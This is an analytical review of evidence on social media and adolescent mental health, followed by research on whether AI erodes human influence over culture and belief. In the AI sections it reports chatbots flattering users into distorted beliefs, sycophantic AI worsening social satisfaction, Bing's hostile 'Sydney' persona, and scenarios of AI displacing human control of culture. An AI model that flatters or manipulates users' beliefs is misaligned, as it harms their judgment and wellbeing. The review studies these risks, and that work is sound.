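School phone bans are easier to enforce than minimum ages, because teachers can see a phone or lock it away. They also apply to whole groups of friends, and schools adopt them at different times. Their weakness as a test of social media is that they restrict phone use only during the school day.

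In *School phone policies and their association with mental wellbeing, phone use, and social media use* (2025), Victoria Goodyear and colleagues compared 1,227 pupils aged 12 to 15 in 30 English schools, 20 of which did not allow recreational phone use. During the school day, pupils in those 20 schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones and about 30 minutes less on social media. But over the whole day, phone and social media use did not clearly differ between the two groups of schools.

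Mental wellbeing did not differ clearly either. On the Warwick–Edinburgh scale, the schools were about half a point apart, and the 95 per cent interval included differences of one to two points in either direction. The study is fairly good evidence that these school rules alone don't transform teenagers' wellbeing. It provides little evidence about what would happen if pupils used social media much less overall. Schools with worse problems may also have been quicker to adopt strict rules, which would hide any benefit from them.

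Sara Abrahamsson found much larger effects in Norway. In *Smartphone Bans, Student Outcomes and Mental Health* (2024), she compared middle schools that introduced bans at different times. After the bans, girls' specialist consultations for psychological problems fell by nearly 60 per cent, bullying fell by more than 40 per cent among both sexes, and girls' grades improved.

Her method accounts better for lasting differences between schools than Goodyear's does. But a 60 per cent fall is surprisingly large for a rule that covers only school hours, and consultations depend on who seeks help as well as on who is ill. A fall in bullying could explain some of the improvement. In that case, the ban may have helped by changing how pupils treated each other at school, even if they used their phones just as much at home.

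In *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes* (2025), David Figlio and Umut Özek studied a large Florida school district. Every school had to enforce the ban, so the study compared schools where pupils had used phones heavily before the ban with schools where they had used them less. Suspensions rose at first, especially among Black pupils. In the second year, test scores rose by about one percentile and unexcused absences fell.

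Better attendance may explain a large part of the higher scores. Figlio and Özek did not measure depression, and a pupil can learn more in a quieter classroom without becoming happier. To use school bans to test the social media hypothesis, researchers would need to record pupils' mental health and their social media use in the evenings and at weekends.

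## How the same evidence leads to opposite verdicts

Governments, scientific bodies and juries have had to decide what to do about social media without a conclusive test. They have drawn on much the same research and reached very different conclusions, partly because some read it more carefully than others, and partly because they disagree about who has to prove what.

### Three American reports

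*Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care* (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026) compares what three American bodies published about social media and adolescents in 2023 and 2024.

| Body | Length | Main conclusion | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Psychological Association (APA) | Two advisories, 6 and 11 pages | Social media is not inherently good or bad for young people | Change risky design features; parents should monitor use |
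| US Surgeon General, a federal health official | 25 pages | There is too little evidence to call the platforms sufficiently safe | Limit access, including through stronger minimum ages |
| National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine | 287 pages | Research does not show that social media changes adolescent health across the population | Be cautious about measures that cover everyone |

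The last two conclusions can both be true, even though they sound like opposites, because evidence too weak to show harm is often too weak to show safety. The Surgeon General wanted proof that the platforms were safe, as a regulator does with a new drug, while the National Academies wanted proof of harm.

The three bodies cited 617 different journal articles between them, but all three cited only four of the same articles, less than 1 per cent of the total. That percentage exaggerates the difference. The Surgeon General cited only 64 articles, so the three bodies could have shared at most 64, and four is about 6 per cent of that maximum.

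The bodies cited broadly similar types of study. Of the 355 articles that were mainly about social media, 17 per cent used a method that could plausibly show cause and effect. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski conclude that the bodies differed mainly in how they interpreted and presented research rather than in the kind they chose. They may be right, but the share of causal studies was 31 per cent for the Surgeon General and 15 per cent for the National Academies. No difference in method was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the Surgeon General's 49 articles are too few to rule out a real difference.

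The bodies also differed in how accurately they reported research. The APA wrote that endless scrolling is especially risky for young people because they are less able to stop, and cited a study of self-control among Mexican-American teenagers that had nothing to do with social media. About a fifth of its citations were to work by members of its own advisory panel. The Surgeon General cited one study as evidence that graphic posts can normalise self-harm, but left out its finding that users often supported each other and gave advice on stopping. The National Academies were more willing to report results that complicated their claims. After describing how laptops distract students, they added that banning laptops had not helped in one experiment, because students without them skipped the class.

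Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski did not check every citation, so these examples don't show how common such errors were. Przybylski is also one of Haidt's critics, and the report they rate most highly is closest to Przybylski's own view. But anyone can look up the study of Mexican-American teenagers and see that it doesn't support the APA's claim.

In 2025 Valerio Capraro and colleagues published *A Consensus Statement on Potential Negative Impacts of Smartphone and Social Media Use on Adolescent Mental Health*, for which more than 120 researchers assessed 26 claims. More than nine in ten agreed that adolescent mental health had declined in several Western countries, that smartphone and social media use correlates with attention problems and behavioural addiction, and that the evidence for age limits and school bans is preliminary.

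Haidt and Odgers could both accept most of that, which limits what the agreement can settle. The claim about phone and social media use concerns only correlation, and participants counted as agreeing if they called a statement even "somewhat accurate". As the title indicates, the panel assessed possible harms and did not weigh them against benefits. Researchers who disliked the exercise could decline to take part, so the percentages describe the participants, not the whole field.

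Helliwell and colleagues, who edited the *World Happiness Report 2026*, take a middle position. They write that many factors caused the fall in young people's happiness, and that heavy social media use is an important part of the explanation in some countries. Teenagers elsewhere use social media about as much, so this verdict holds only if social media does more damage in some societies than in others.

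### What it costs to be wrong

A criminal court convicts only if the evidence proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt, because convicting an innocent person is much worse than acquitting a guilty one. A civil court requires only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that a claim is more likely true than false. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to apply the civil standard to whether social media is safe. They argue that a false alarm would do little harm, because children would only have to wait until 16 and could keep in touch in other ways, while missing a real danger would leave millions of children to suffer mental illness, self-harm and online abuse.

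Their argument supports a lower standard of proof than the one they ask for. They say civil courts use the preponderance standard because neither kind of error is consistently worse. If missing a danger is far worse than a false alarm, acting on a probability well below 50 per cent can be sensible, just as people insure their houses against fires that will probably never happen.

Odgers thinks a false alarm would do much more harm, because isolated or abused teenagers would lose support and governments would neglect other causes of distress. Some survey evidence fits her concern. In a Pew survey that Haidt and Rausch cite, 52 per cent of American teenagers said that what they saw on social media made them feel more accepted or supported. Helliwell and colleagues found that, among girls in the UK and Ireland, the difference in life satisfaction between those with a strong and a weak sense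 of belonging at school was four times as large as the difference between light and heavy users of social media. Both differences are only correlations, but a government that focused only on phones might neglect something more important.

Other evidence suggests that banning under-16s from social media would do little harm. In a 2025 British survey, also cited by Haidt and Rausch, 55 per cent of people aged 16 to 24 said such a ban would make life better, and 22 per cent said it would make life worse. But a majority can favour a ban even if it would seriously harm a lonely minority.

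A simple comparison shows where the two sides differ. Let *p* be the probability that social media does serious harm, *H* the size of that harm, *e* the share of it that an age limit would prevent, and *C* the cost of the limit, including lost support and neglected causes. The limit is worth having if

*p* × *e* × *H* > *C*

or, rearranged, if *p* is greater than *C* / (*e* × *H*). The table sets *H* at 100 and uses invented values for the rest.

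| Age limit | Cost *C* | Harm prevented *e* | Probability of harm needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap and fairly effective | 5 | 50% | 10% |
| Cheap but mostly ignored | 5 | 10% | 50% |
| Costly and fairly effective | 30 | 50% | 60% |
| Costly and mostly ignored | 30 | 10% | never worth it |

Two people who both think there is a 55 per cent chance of serious harm can therefore disagree about an age limit, because one puts its drawbacks at 5 and the other at 30. More studies of whether social media causes depression would not resolve this. The two people would need to know how many teenagers obey the limit and what happens to those who relied on the platforms for support. These questions are connected, because if teenagers ignore the limit, it does little harm to those who are isolated, though it can still use up money and political attention.

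The required probability also depends on the remedy. Stopping an app from recommending children's accounts to strangers takes very little away from teenagers, so it needs less evidence than an age limit. Haidt and Odgers can agree on changes to the platforms while disagreeing about depression. The calculation can also be made without knowing what caused the rise in the 2010s, because *p* concerns harm that a government could prevent now.

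### What the courts decided

On 24 March 2026 a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law. The case was mainly about whether Meta had misled young people, though Lee (2026), in *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children in 1st wave*, reported that the jury had found Meta harmful to children's mental health. According to the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), jurors had to count the under-18s who would not have used a platform if they had been properly informed of the alleged risks. The jury found 75,000 violations and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The judge had kept most of the evidence about harm across the state for a second trial, without a jury.

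The next day, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M. She said that using social media as a child had addicted her and worsened her mental health, according to Fortune (2026). The Superior Court of California's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube has seven yes-or-no questions about the platform's design, its warnings and whether its negligence was a "substantial factor" in harming K.G.M., but none about teenagers in general. Her lawyers told MLex that the jurors had split 10 to 2. The companies were ordered to pay $6 million, 70 per cent of it from Meta. A judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, and both companies had appealed by mid-July, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

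The second New Mexico trial came closer to addressing the question of historical trends. On 6 August the judge ruled that Meta's platforms were "a significant contributing cause" of the state's youth mental health crisis. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million towards reducing the harm, according to Good Morning America. Two of the three reports were exhibits in the case. The judge relied on the Surgeon General's report to describe the dangers of social media, and on the National Academies' report for a list of other proposed causes, including gun violence, poverty and isolation.

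Those other causes did not excuse Meta. A company that contributes to a public nuisance has to reduce the harm it does even if the crisis has many other causes, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. To answer the historical question, however, the judge would have needed to know how much smaller the rise would have been without social media.

One expert witness, Zachary Ward, used a 2023 state survey and other research to estimate that 21 per cent of New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. He adjusted for the confounding factors that the survey recorded, but others may remain.

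Even if the estimate is right, it applies to all cases in 2023, not to the increase over the previous decade. Suppose the 21 per cent applied equally to every measure of mental health, and social media had caused no cases in 2013. The First Judicial District Court found that major depressive episodes among young New Mexicans had more than doubled over about ten years. For every 100 cases at the start there were at least 200 at the end, and 21 per cent of 200 is 42, less than half of the 100 extra cases. But persistent sadness had risen by only 16 per cent, or from every 100 cases to 116. Social media would have caused 24 of the 116, more than the whole increase.

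### Why cigarettes were an easier case

Felton suggests that researchers combine several imperfect kinds of evidence about social media, as Jerome Cornfield and five colleagues did for cigarettes in *Smoking and Lung Cancer* (1959). Nobody could randomly assign people to smoke for thirty years, and the statistician Ronald Fisher had argued that a genetic trait might lead people both to smoke and to get cancer.

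Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers. Cornfield and his colleagues showed that if smoking were harmless and a hidden trait explained the whole difference, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. A trait that was three times as common among smokers could give them at most three times the risk, even if only people with the trait ever got lung cancer. Nobody knew of a trait that came close to a ninefold difference.

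The same reasoning gives much weaker protection to a doubled risk of depression. Suppose that 60 per cent of heavy social media users had emotional problems in childhood, compared with 20 per cent of other teenagers. Suppose also that 24 per cent of people with such problems become depressed, compared with 4 per cent of those without. The rates of depression are then

heavy users: 0.6 × 24 + 0.4 × 4 = 16 per cent

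others: 0.2 × 24 + 0.8 × 4 = 8 per cent

In this example, heavy users have twice the risk even though social media has no effect. Childhood problems alone could explain the whole gap only if their influence were strong, but several weaker influences together could also explain it.

The size of the link was only one part of the case against cigarettes.

| Evidence | Cigarettes and lung cancer | Social media and teenage mental health |
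|---|---|---|
| Size of the link | About nine times the risk | About twice the risk for heavy users |
| Effect of a larger dose | Risk rose with the number smoked | Varies by sex and region |
| Order of events | Researchers followed smokers until some fell ill | Studies disagree about which comes first |
| Effect of stopping | Former smokers had a lower risk than people who continued | Small average gains within weeks |
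| Experiments | Tobacco tar caused tumours in mice | Randomised trials, mostly short and with adults |
| Outcome | Tumours and deaths | Mostly answers to questionnaires |

Social media research has a clear advantage over tobacco research in that it includes randomised trials in people, but its results are less consistent. In the PISA data described by Helliwell and colleagues, boys in Western Europe who used social media for more than seven hours a day rated their lives almost half a point lower than those who used it for less than one hour. In the other 35 countries, the difference for boys was close to zero. If social media is harmful, its harm seems to depend much more on the surroundings than tobacco's does.

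With cigarettes, showing that the product was dangerous also explained much of the historical trend. Suppose half of all adults smoke and have nine times the risk of the other half. Of every ten cases, nine would be among smokers, and eight of those would not have happened without cigarettes. In the earlier example based on British teenagers, heavy social media use could account for only about a sixth of depression, even if the whole link was causal. However, if social media has large spillovers, comparing users with non-users would miss much more of the damage than it did for cigarettes.

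Combining imperfect studies works best when they don't share the same faults. Smokers who misremembered their habits could bias a survey, but not an experiment on mice. Haidt and Rausch present seven lines of evidence on social media, but three of them are testimony from people, many of whom have read the same news stories about phones. Suppose the result from each line is twice as likely if social media is harmful as it is if social media is safe. Seven independent lines would multiply the odds of harm by 2⁷, or 128, and raise an even chance to more than 99 per cent. If shared errors mean that the seven provide only as much evidence as two independent lines, the odds rise fourfold, and the probability of harm is 80 per cent.

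## What is claimed about AI's effect on culture and belief, and what has been measured

People who worry about AI's influence on society often make two claims at once. One is about cultural disempowerment, the loss of human influence over which ideas, art and norms spread, as AI makes and passes on more of them. The other is about epistemic disempowerment, the loss of people's ability to form accurate beliefs and judgments of their own because they rely on AI. Either could happen without the other. Someone could get all their music from AI and still think carefully about politics, and a country's newspapers could employ only human columnists who all rely on a chatbot for their opinions.

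The claim about AI's effect on culture is a theory about whole societies. Most measurements so far concern the claim about individuals, which is easier to study.

### How culture could stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) treats culture as a population of ideas, habits, stories and values that compete to spread, much as species do. Until now, all of them have depended on people to invent them, repeat them and act on them. This protected people in two ways. Ideas that helped a community, such as a good recipe or a fair way of settling quarrels, spread as the community prospered. Creeds that ruined their followers eventually died out as they lost followers, so although many harmful ideas survived, the damage they could do was limited.

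AI could take over people's roles in culture. Printing presses and cameras changed how culture spread, but people still had to write the books and read them. An AI system can write a song, recommend it and discuss it with listeners. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to adopt AI because it is cheap, adapts to each user and is more patient than most friends can be. As more conversation and entertainment passes through AI, people who avoid it will also miss more.

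Once AI systems create, select and pass on much of culture, an idea's success will depend partly on how easily those systems can understand and reproduce it. Nothing in that process favours ideas that are good for people. A creed that ruined its human followers could keep spreading because machines would go on repeating it. AI could also test thousands of versions of a conspiracy theory and find the most gripping one before people had learned to resist it.

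Kulveit and colleagues give an early example of AI carrying a cultural pattern. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became moody or hostile. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models from other companies. But people also spread the pattern, because it made a good story.

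Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which human culture flourishes but matters less. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but whose cultures are marginal in the states around them. In the worst outcome they describe, AI systems make culture mostly for each other, and people can neither follow it nor benefit from it.

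The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that AI may dominate the supply of culture, but people will still control the demand as long as they have most of the money. It argues that people who consume harmful things will visibly do badly, and others will copy those who are doing well. The essay doesn't present this as decisive, and accepts that the danger is much greater if people also lose their economic power. Copying successful people is also a weak defence against a harm that spreads to everyone, because then nobody is doing noticeably better.

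### What 1.5 million conversations contained

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of the individual problem in real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic when they wrote the paper, and the other two had helped to write *Gradual Disempowerment*. By their definition, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that:

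1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate;
2. her value judgments are not true to her own values;
3. her actions don't fit her values.

In their example, someone has to decide whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. A chatbot could convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It could pressure her into putting jobs above wildlife when she cares more about wildlife. Or it could draft a public comment for her that misstates her view. Losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars when GPS is available, doesn't by itself count as disempowerment in this sense.

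Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a user's deeper values are or what she did next, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could disempower the user. They count this potential as severe if, for example, the chatbot confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, or the user lets the chatbot make decisions in many parts of her life.

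The sample was 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a test, more than 95 per cent of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human ratings.

| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% |
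| Severe potential for distorted value judgments | between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential for distorted actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severely vulnerable user | about 0.3% |
| Signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against her values | 0.018% |

Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software, which made up about 40 per cent of all use. Distorted beliefs usually developed when users asked for confirmation, the chatbot flattered them, and they built on its answer. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and immediately regretted it.

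Sharma and colleagues calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. This rate is so low that if the method wrongly flagged just one harmless conversation in every 2,000, about two thirds of the severe cases would be false alarms. Missed cases would instead make the estimate too low, and users who never realise they hold a false belief, or never return to express regret, leave no sign of harm.

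The study also can't show how many people are affected, because it examined each conversation separately. If the risk were the same for everyone, a person with 1,000 conversations a year would have a 53 per cent chance of at least one severe case. If instead a small group has such conversations every day, most users will never have one.

### A rise with several possible causes

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues used a different sample to look for a trend. They classified more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent.

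Conversations about risky topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the change of subject can't explain the whole increase. Anthropic released two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, in May. If they were the only cause, the rate should have jumped when they came out, but it climbed over several months. Users may also have grown more comfortable confiding in a chatbot.

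The kind of conversation people rate may also have changed. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 ratings are about plain mistakes, and 20, or 2 per cent, are of conversations with disempowerment potential. If a better model cuts the ratings about mistakes to 200, the same 20 conversations make up 3.3 per cent of the 600 ratings left in total. Sharma and colleagues could not separate these explanations with their data, and think that several probably contributed.

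### Chatbots and loneliness

Trials can show whether AI causes a change, at least over a few weeks. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* reports the trial mentioned earlier, which paid people to give up AI for two weeks. Although 84 per cent of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, not company, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more among those who quit for two weeks than among those who quit for a day. Two weeks after the trial ended, the difference was 0.16. The two-week group also met more people in person, and some described asking relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of a chatbot. Their mood and general wellbeing did not clearly change.

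The quitters were paid to stay off AI and earned far more than the control group, which may explain why 86 per cent of them finished the trial, compared with 74 per cent of the control group. The loneliness result was similar after the researchers adjusted for the dropouts, but the extra money may also have contributed to it.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of one chatbot that ranged from cold and formal to warm and friendship-seeking. Participants talked to it for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. At first, they rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet users of the warm versions felt 6 points sadder when conversations ended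 and were more inclined to seek AI companionship in future.

The chatbot's warmth made no clear difference to social health, a combined measure of loneliness and social ties. The estimated benefit was 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.02 to 0.10. This is good evidence that a warmer chatbot doesn't greatly change people's social lives within a month. It is weaker evidence about the effect of using a chatbot at all, because both groups had one.

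Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, in one of nine versions of the task. Those who used it longer each day were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, and socialised less, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so the result doesn't show that longer use caused these differences. Someone having a bad month may both feel lonelier and talk to a chatbot more.

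The worst results come from chatbots that flatter and readily agree with their users. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested such chatbots in five studies with 3,075 participants, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. After three weeks, people were nearly as likely to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their real social lives.

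Some trials found no harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The two groups showed no overall difference in loneliness or relationships. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a trial at several institutions in which loneliness fell over a semester in both groups, but faster among students who used an AI program designed to support wellbeing. A chatbot's effect on loneliness therefore seems to depend on its design and what it replaces.

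### More ideas each, fewer between them

AI can help every writer and still make a group's work less varied. Suppose ten people each think of three ideas, all different, so that the group has 30. With a chatbot, each person has five, but four of those are suggestions that everyone received, so the group has only 14 different ideas.

In one idea-generation experiment, people who used ChatGPT produced more ideas each, but the group's ideas became more alike, according to *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026). *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), a study of papers from a computing conference, summarises two more experiments with similar results. Doshi and Hauser found that AI suggestions made individual stories better but more similar to one another, and Padmakumar and He found that argumentative essays became less diverse when people wrote them with a model trained to follow instructions.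 One reason may be that so many people use the same assistant. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that using several assistants with different roles could expose writers to a wider range of ideas.

It is harder to establish that public writing has become more uniform since ChatGPT appeared. Researchers often convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measure how closely two lists *a* and *b* point in the same direction:

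similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Some researchers measure how alike texts are by averaging the cosine similarity of their embeddings over many pairs. Fengming Liu earlier used this method on Reddit comments and seemed to find that conservative users' comments had become more alike after late 2022. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, found that the result was mostly an effect of length. When they cut the same 20,000 comments to different lengths, average similarity rose from 0.904 at ten words to 0.968 at 150, eight times the change in the original study.

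Conservatives' comments on Reddit shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stopped shrinking. Their measured similarity fell and levelled off at the same time, which looked like a break in the trend. To test whether comment length explained this, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, from any group and any month. The random comments reproduced 81 per cent of the supposed difference between conservatives and liberals. On Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, the same test reproduced all of an apparent convergence after ChatGPT. Once length was properly accounted for, the two political camps on Reddit grew more alike between 2019 and 2022 and stopped converging before ChatGPT arrived.

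This means a graph showing that texts on a website have become more similar is poor evidence of AI's influence unless someone has checked their length. It doesn't overturn the experiments, and Liu and Shu treat Doshi and Hauser's effect as genuine.

### Working without the chatbot afterwards

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested whether a few minutes of AI help makes people worse at working alone. In their first experiment, everyone did 12 fraction problems, and some people had help from a chatbot that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and set three more problems. The people who had been given the chatbot solved 57 per cent of these, and the others solved 74 per cent.

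Part of that gap may come from a flaw in the design. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with a chatbot could copy the answers and stay in. In a second experiment, with 585 people, they used a test taken beforehand to decide whom to exclude. The gap shrank to 6 points, 71 per cent against 77. The chatbot group also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

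The remaining gap may reflect less practice rather than a skill weakened by AI. The control group had just solved 11 problems unaided, while most of the others had asked the chatbot for answers. Those who asked only for hints did about as well as the control group, but they had chosen to use the chatbot that way and may have been keener to learn. The same self-selection problem affects a comparison in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), where people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not.

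Working with fractions and solving puzzles are also fairly different from judging what is true. Liu and colleagues report similar harm in a third experiment, on reading comprehension, which is more relevant to that ability. An experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, cited by Sharma and colleagues, is more relevant still. In it, an opinionated writing assistant shifted the opinions in the texts that people wrote with it. None of these studies shows whether years of AI use would weaken people's judgment when they are not using it.

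### Indicators, and what adoption figures miss

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking human influence across society. For culture, they suggest measuring:

- how much widely consumed content is made mainly by people and how much by AI;
- how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are;
- how the ways in which culture passes between people change as AI spreads;
- how well AI systems can sway emotions, write persuasively and invent ideologies.

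They also want companies to monitor how AI products influence their users. For the economy, they propose measuring AI's share of national output and of major company decisions. For politics, they suggest tracking the complexity of new laws and the use of AI in courts, policymaking and security. They would also watch for links between these areas, such as AI's role in lobbying.

Kirk and colleagues surveyed their British participants and found that 33 per cent had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4 per cent did so daily.

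*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed measures don't distinguish empowering uses of AI from disempowering ones. If AI writes all of a programmer's code, she may have lost control of her work, or she may be building things she could not have built without it. Kulveit and colleagues list the same difficulty as an open research question. In the invented cases below, the same rise in a measure could indicate either empowerment or disempowerment.

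| What rises | People gain influence if | People lose influence if |
|---|---|---|
| Share of songs made with AI | someone who plays no instrument can finally produce the tune in her head | she picks from whatever the software offers |
| Time spent with AI companions | a shy man rehearses a conversation and then calls his friend | he stops calling |
| Share of company decisions made by AI | managers set the goals and check the results | managers approve plans they don't understand |

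The objector suggests combining adoption figures with interviews, and asking whether people can predict what an AI system will do. People could also report whether they feel disempowered. But Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations in which they had apparently adopted distorted beliefs, so people who have been misled may be the least likely to report a problem.

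A more direct test is to plant bad decisions in the work people are supposed to check and count how many they catch. If officials approve nearly everything an AI system proposes, including the planted errors, they are only rubber-stamping its decisions. A reply to the same post points out that such tests miss failures caused by the institution, such as when staff spot an error but don't act on it for fear of being held liable.

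## Which obstacles carry over to AI, and which tests could be prepared now

Gradual disempowerment is a diffuse harm claim, so its supporters have to establish the same five links as Putnam and Haidt. Some links are easier to test for AI than they were for television or social media, mainly because conversations leave a written record and researchers can give or withhold access, but others are harder to test.

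| Link | Television | Social media | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outcome got worse | Surveys of trust and membership | Surveys, diagnoses, hospital records, deaths | Unaided tests of judgment, but no agreed measure of influence over culture |
| Exposure rose at a fitting time | Known dates, rough viewing hours | Known dates, unreliable estimates of use | Dated releases and logged conversations, but models keep changing |
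| Exposure harms individuals | Mostly correlations | Many short trials, mostly of adults | Many short trials with conflicting results |
| The harm adds up to the trend | Places with good and poor reception | Staggered access, few group trials | Few places without AI, but schools could run group trials |
| Rival causes explain less | Work, inequality, lost organisers | Recession, opioids, lost independence | Social media itself, among others |

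### The five links for AI

Ladd and Putnam disagreed about which clubs to count, but both could count members. Human influence over culture has no comparable unit of measurement, and Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that researchers lack external reference points for judging how well many social systems serve people. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people who write about losing control to AI often don't define control. Their own definition is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them.

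A researcher could turn that definition into a survey by asking people what they want to achieve this year and checking a year later whether they did. But if a chatbot had talked them into their goals, they might achieve more of them and still have less influence than before, so the researcher would also have to find out where the goals came from. People's own judgment is easier to measure, because schools already test what pupils can do without help.

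Exposure is easier to date than it was for television. Sharma and colleagues tracked rated conversations month by month and found that by November 2025 the user seemed moderately vulnerable in about 4 per cent of them. But AI has spread so fast that few unexposed people are left to compare with users. ChatGPT opened to the public in late 2022 and now has more than 900 million weekly users. People who avoid chatbots still read AI summaries in search results and worksheets that teachers wrote with AI.

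Trials of whether AI harms individuals are becoming more common. Stanford's SCALE Initiative, in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), counted 52 causal studies of AI in education in November, up from 20 in March. Only five of the new studies of students took place in American schools.

In the fractions experiments described earlier, people who had used a chatbot did worse after it was taken away. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay, and randomly chose which of them could use AI. On tests without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 0.28 standard deviations higher immediately afterwards and 0.21 higher a week later.

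The conflict may be partly due to how students used ChatGPT. In the chat logs, most of the AI users asked it to explain things, and the gains faded among the 9 per cent who mainly had it do the work. But that group is small, and because students chose how to use ChatGPT, it may have differed from the rest in other ways. The students also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so pessimists can argue that newer models would do more of the students' work, while optimists can argue that they explain things better.

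Effects on a whole group are harder to detect. Suppose everyone in a class gets essay ideas from the same chatbot except one girl, who hears those ideas at lunch. A trial that compares her essay with her classmates' may find little difference, even though the whole class has started to think alike.

Social media is now another possible cause of harms attributed to AI. Teenagers see AI-made videos in the same feeds that Haidt blames for depression, and Australia introduced its minimum age for social media while chatbots were spreading. If young Australians' concentration changes by 2028, researchers will have trouble telling whether the minimum age or chatbots were responsible.

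The companies that sell AI hold most of the data, so outsiders can't repeat Sharma and colleagues' analysis on the same conversations. Companies also help to run many of the trials. The LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi (2025) reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* that pupils who got help from an AI tutor solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 per cent for pupils who had only human tutors. OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) describes an experiment with Bocconi University in which ChatGPT and training in causal reasoning each improved students' work on an assignment. Both results may be right, but neither shows how well students judge things on their own after years of using AI.

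According to the University of Cambridge, Orben and Matias propose that governments require less evidence before trying a remedy if a company has obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret. This would give companies a reason to share data, but it wouldn't by itself show whether the product was harmful.

### Can evidence from today count against a future loss?

Critics of AI forecasts often complain that no evidence could refute the forecasts. Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes this complaint about Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's argument that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Mechanize considers their theory "functionally unfalsifiable" if it predicts only what future systems will do and nothing testable about earlier ones.

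The complaint also applies to part of the case for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose economic influence during a boom and cultural influence while the arts flourished, so neither prosperity nor lively arts would be evidence against their view. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that the argument is too abstract to assess, and asks for examples of strong incentives to do things that harm people.

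The critics go too far if they mean that no evidence could ever test the forecast by Kulveit and colleagues. If AI wrote 80 per cent of what people read and readers still decided which ideas spread, that would count heavily against it. However, the forecast has no numbers or dates.

Defenders can reply, with sound logic, that weak effects today don't refute their claim because the danger lies beyond a future threshold. The bowling league that needed 30 of its 40 members would have looked healthy after losing nine, but its secretary could have counted the members and warned that it was close to folding. Kulveit and colleagues list the thresholds for human influence as an open question, so nobody can yet give such a warning about culture.

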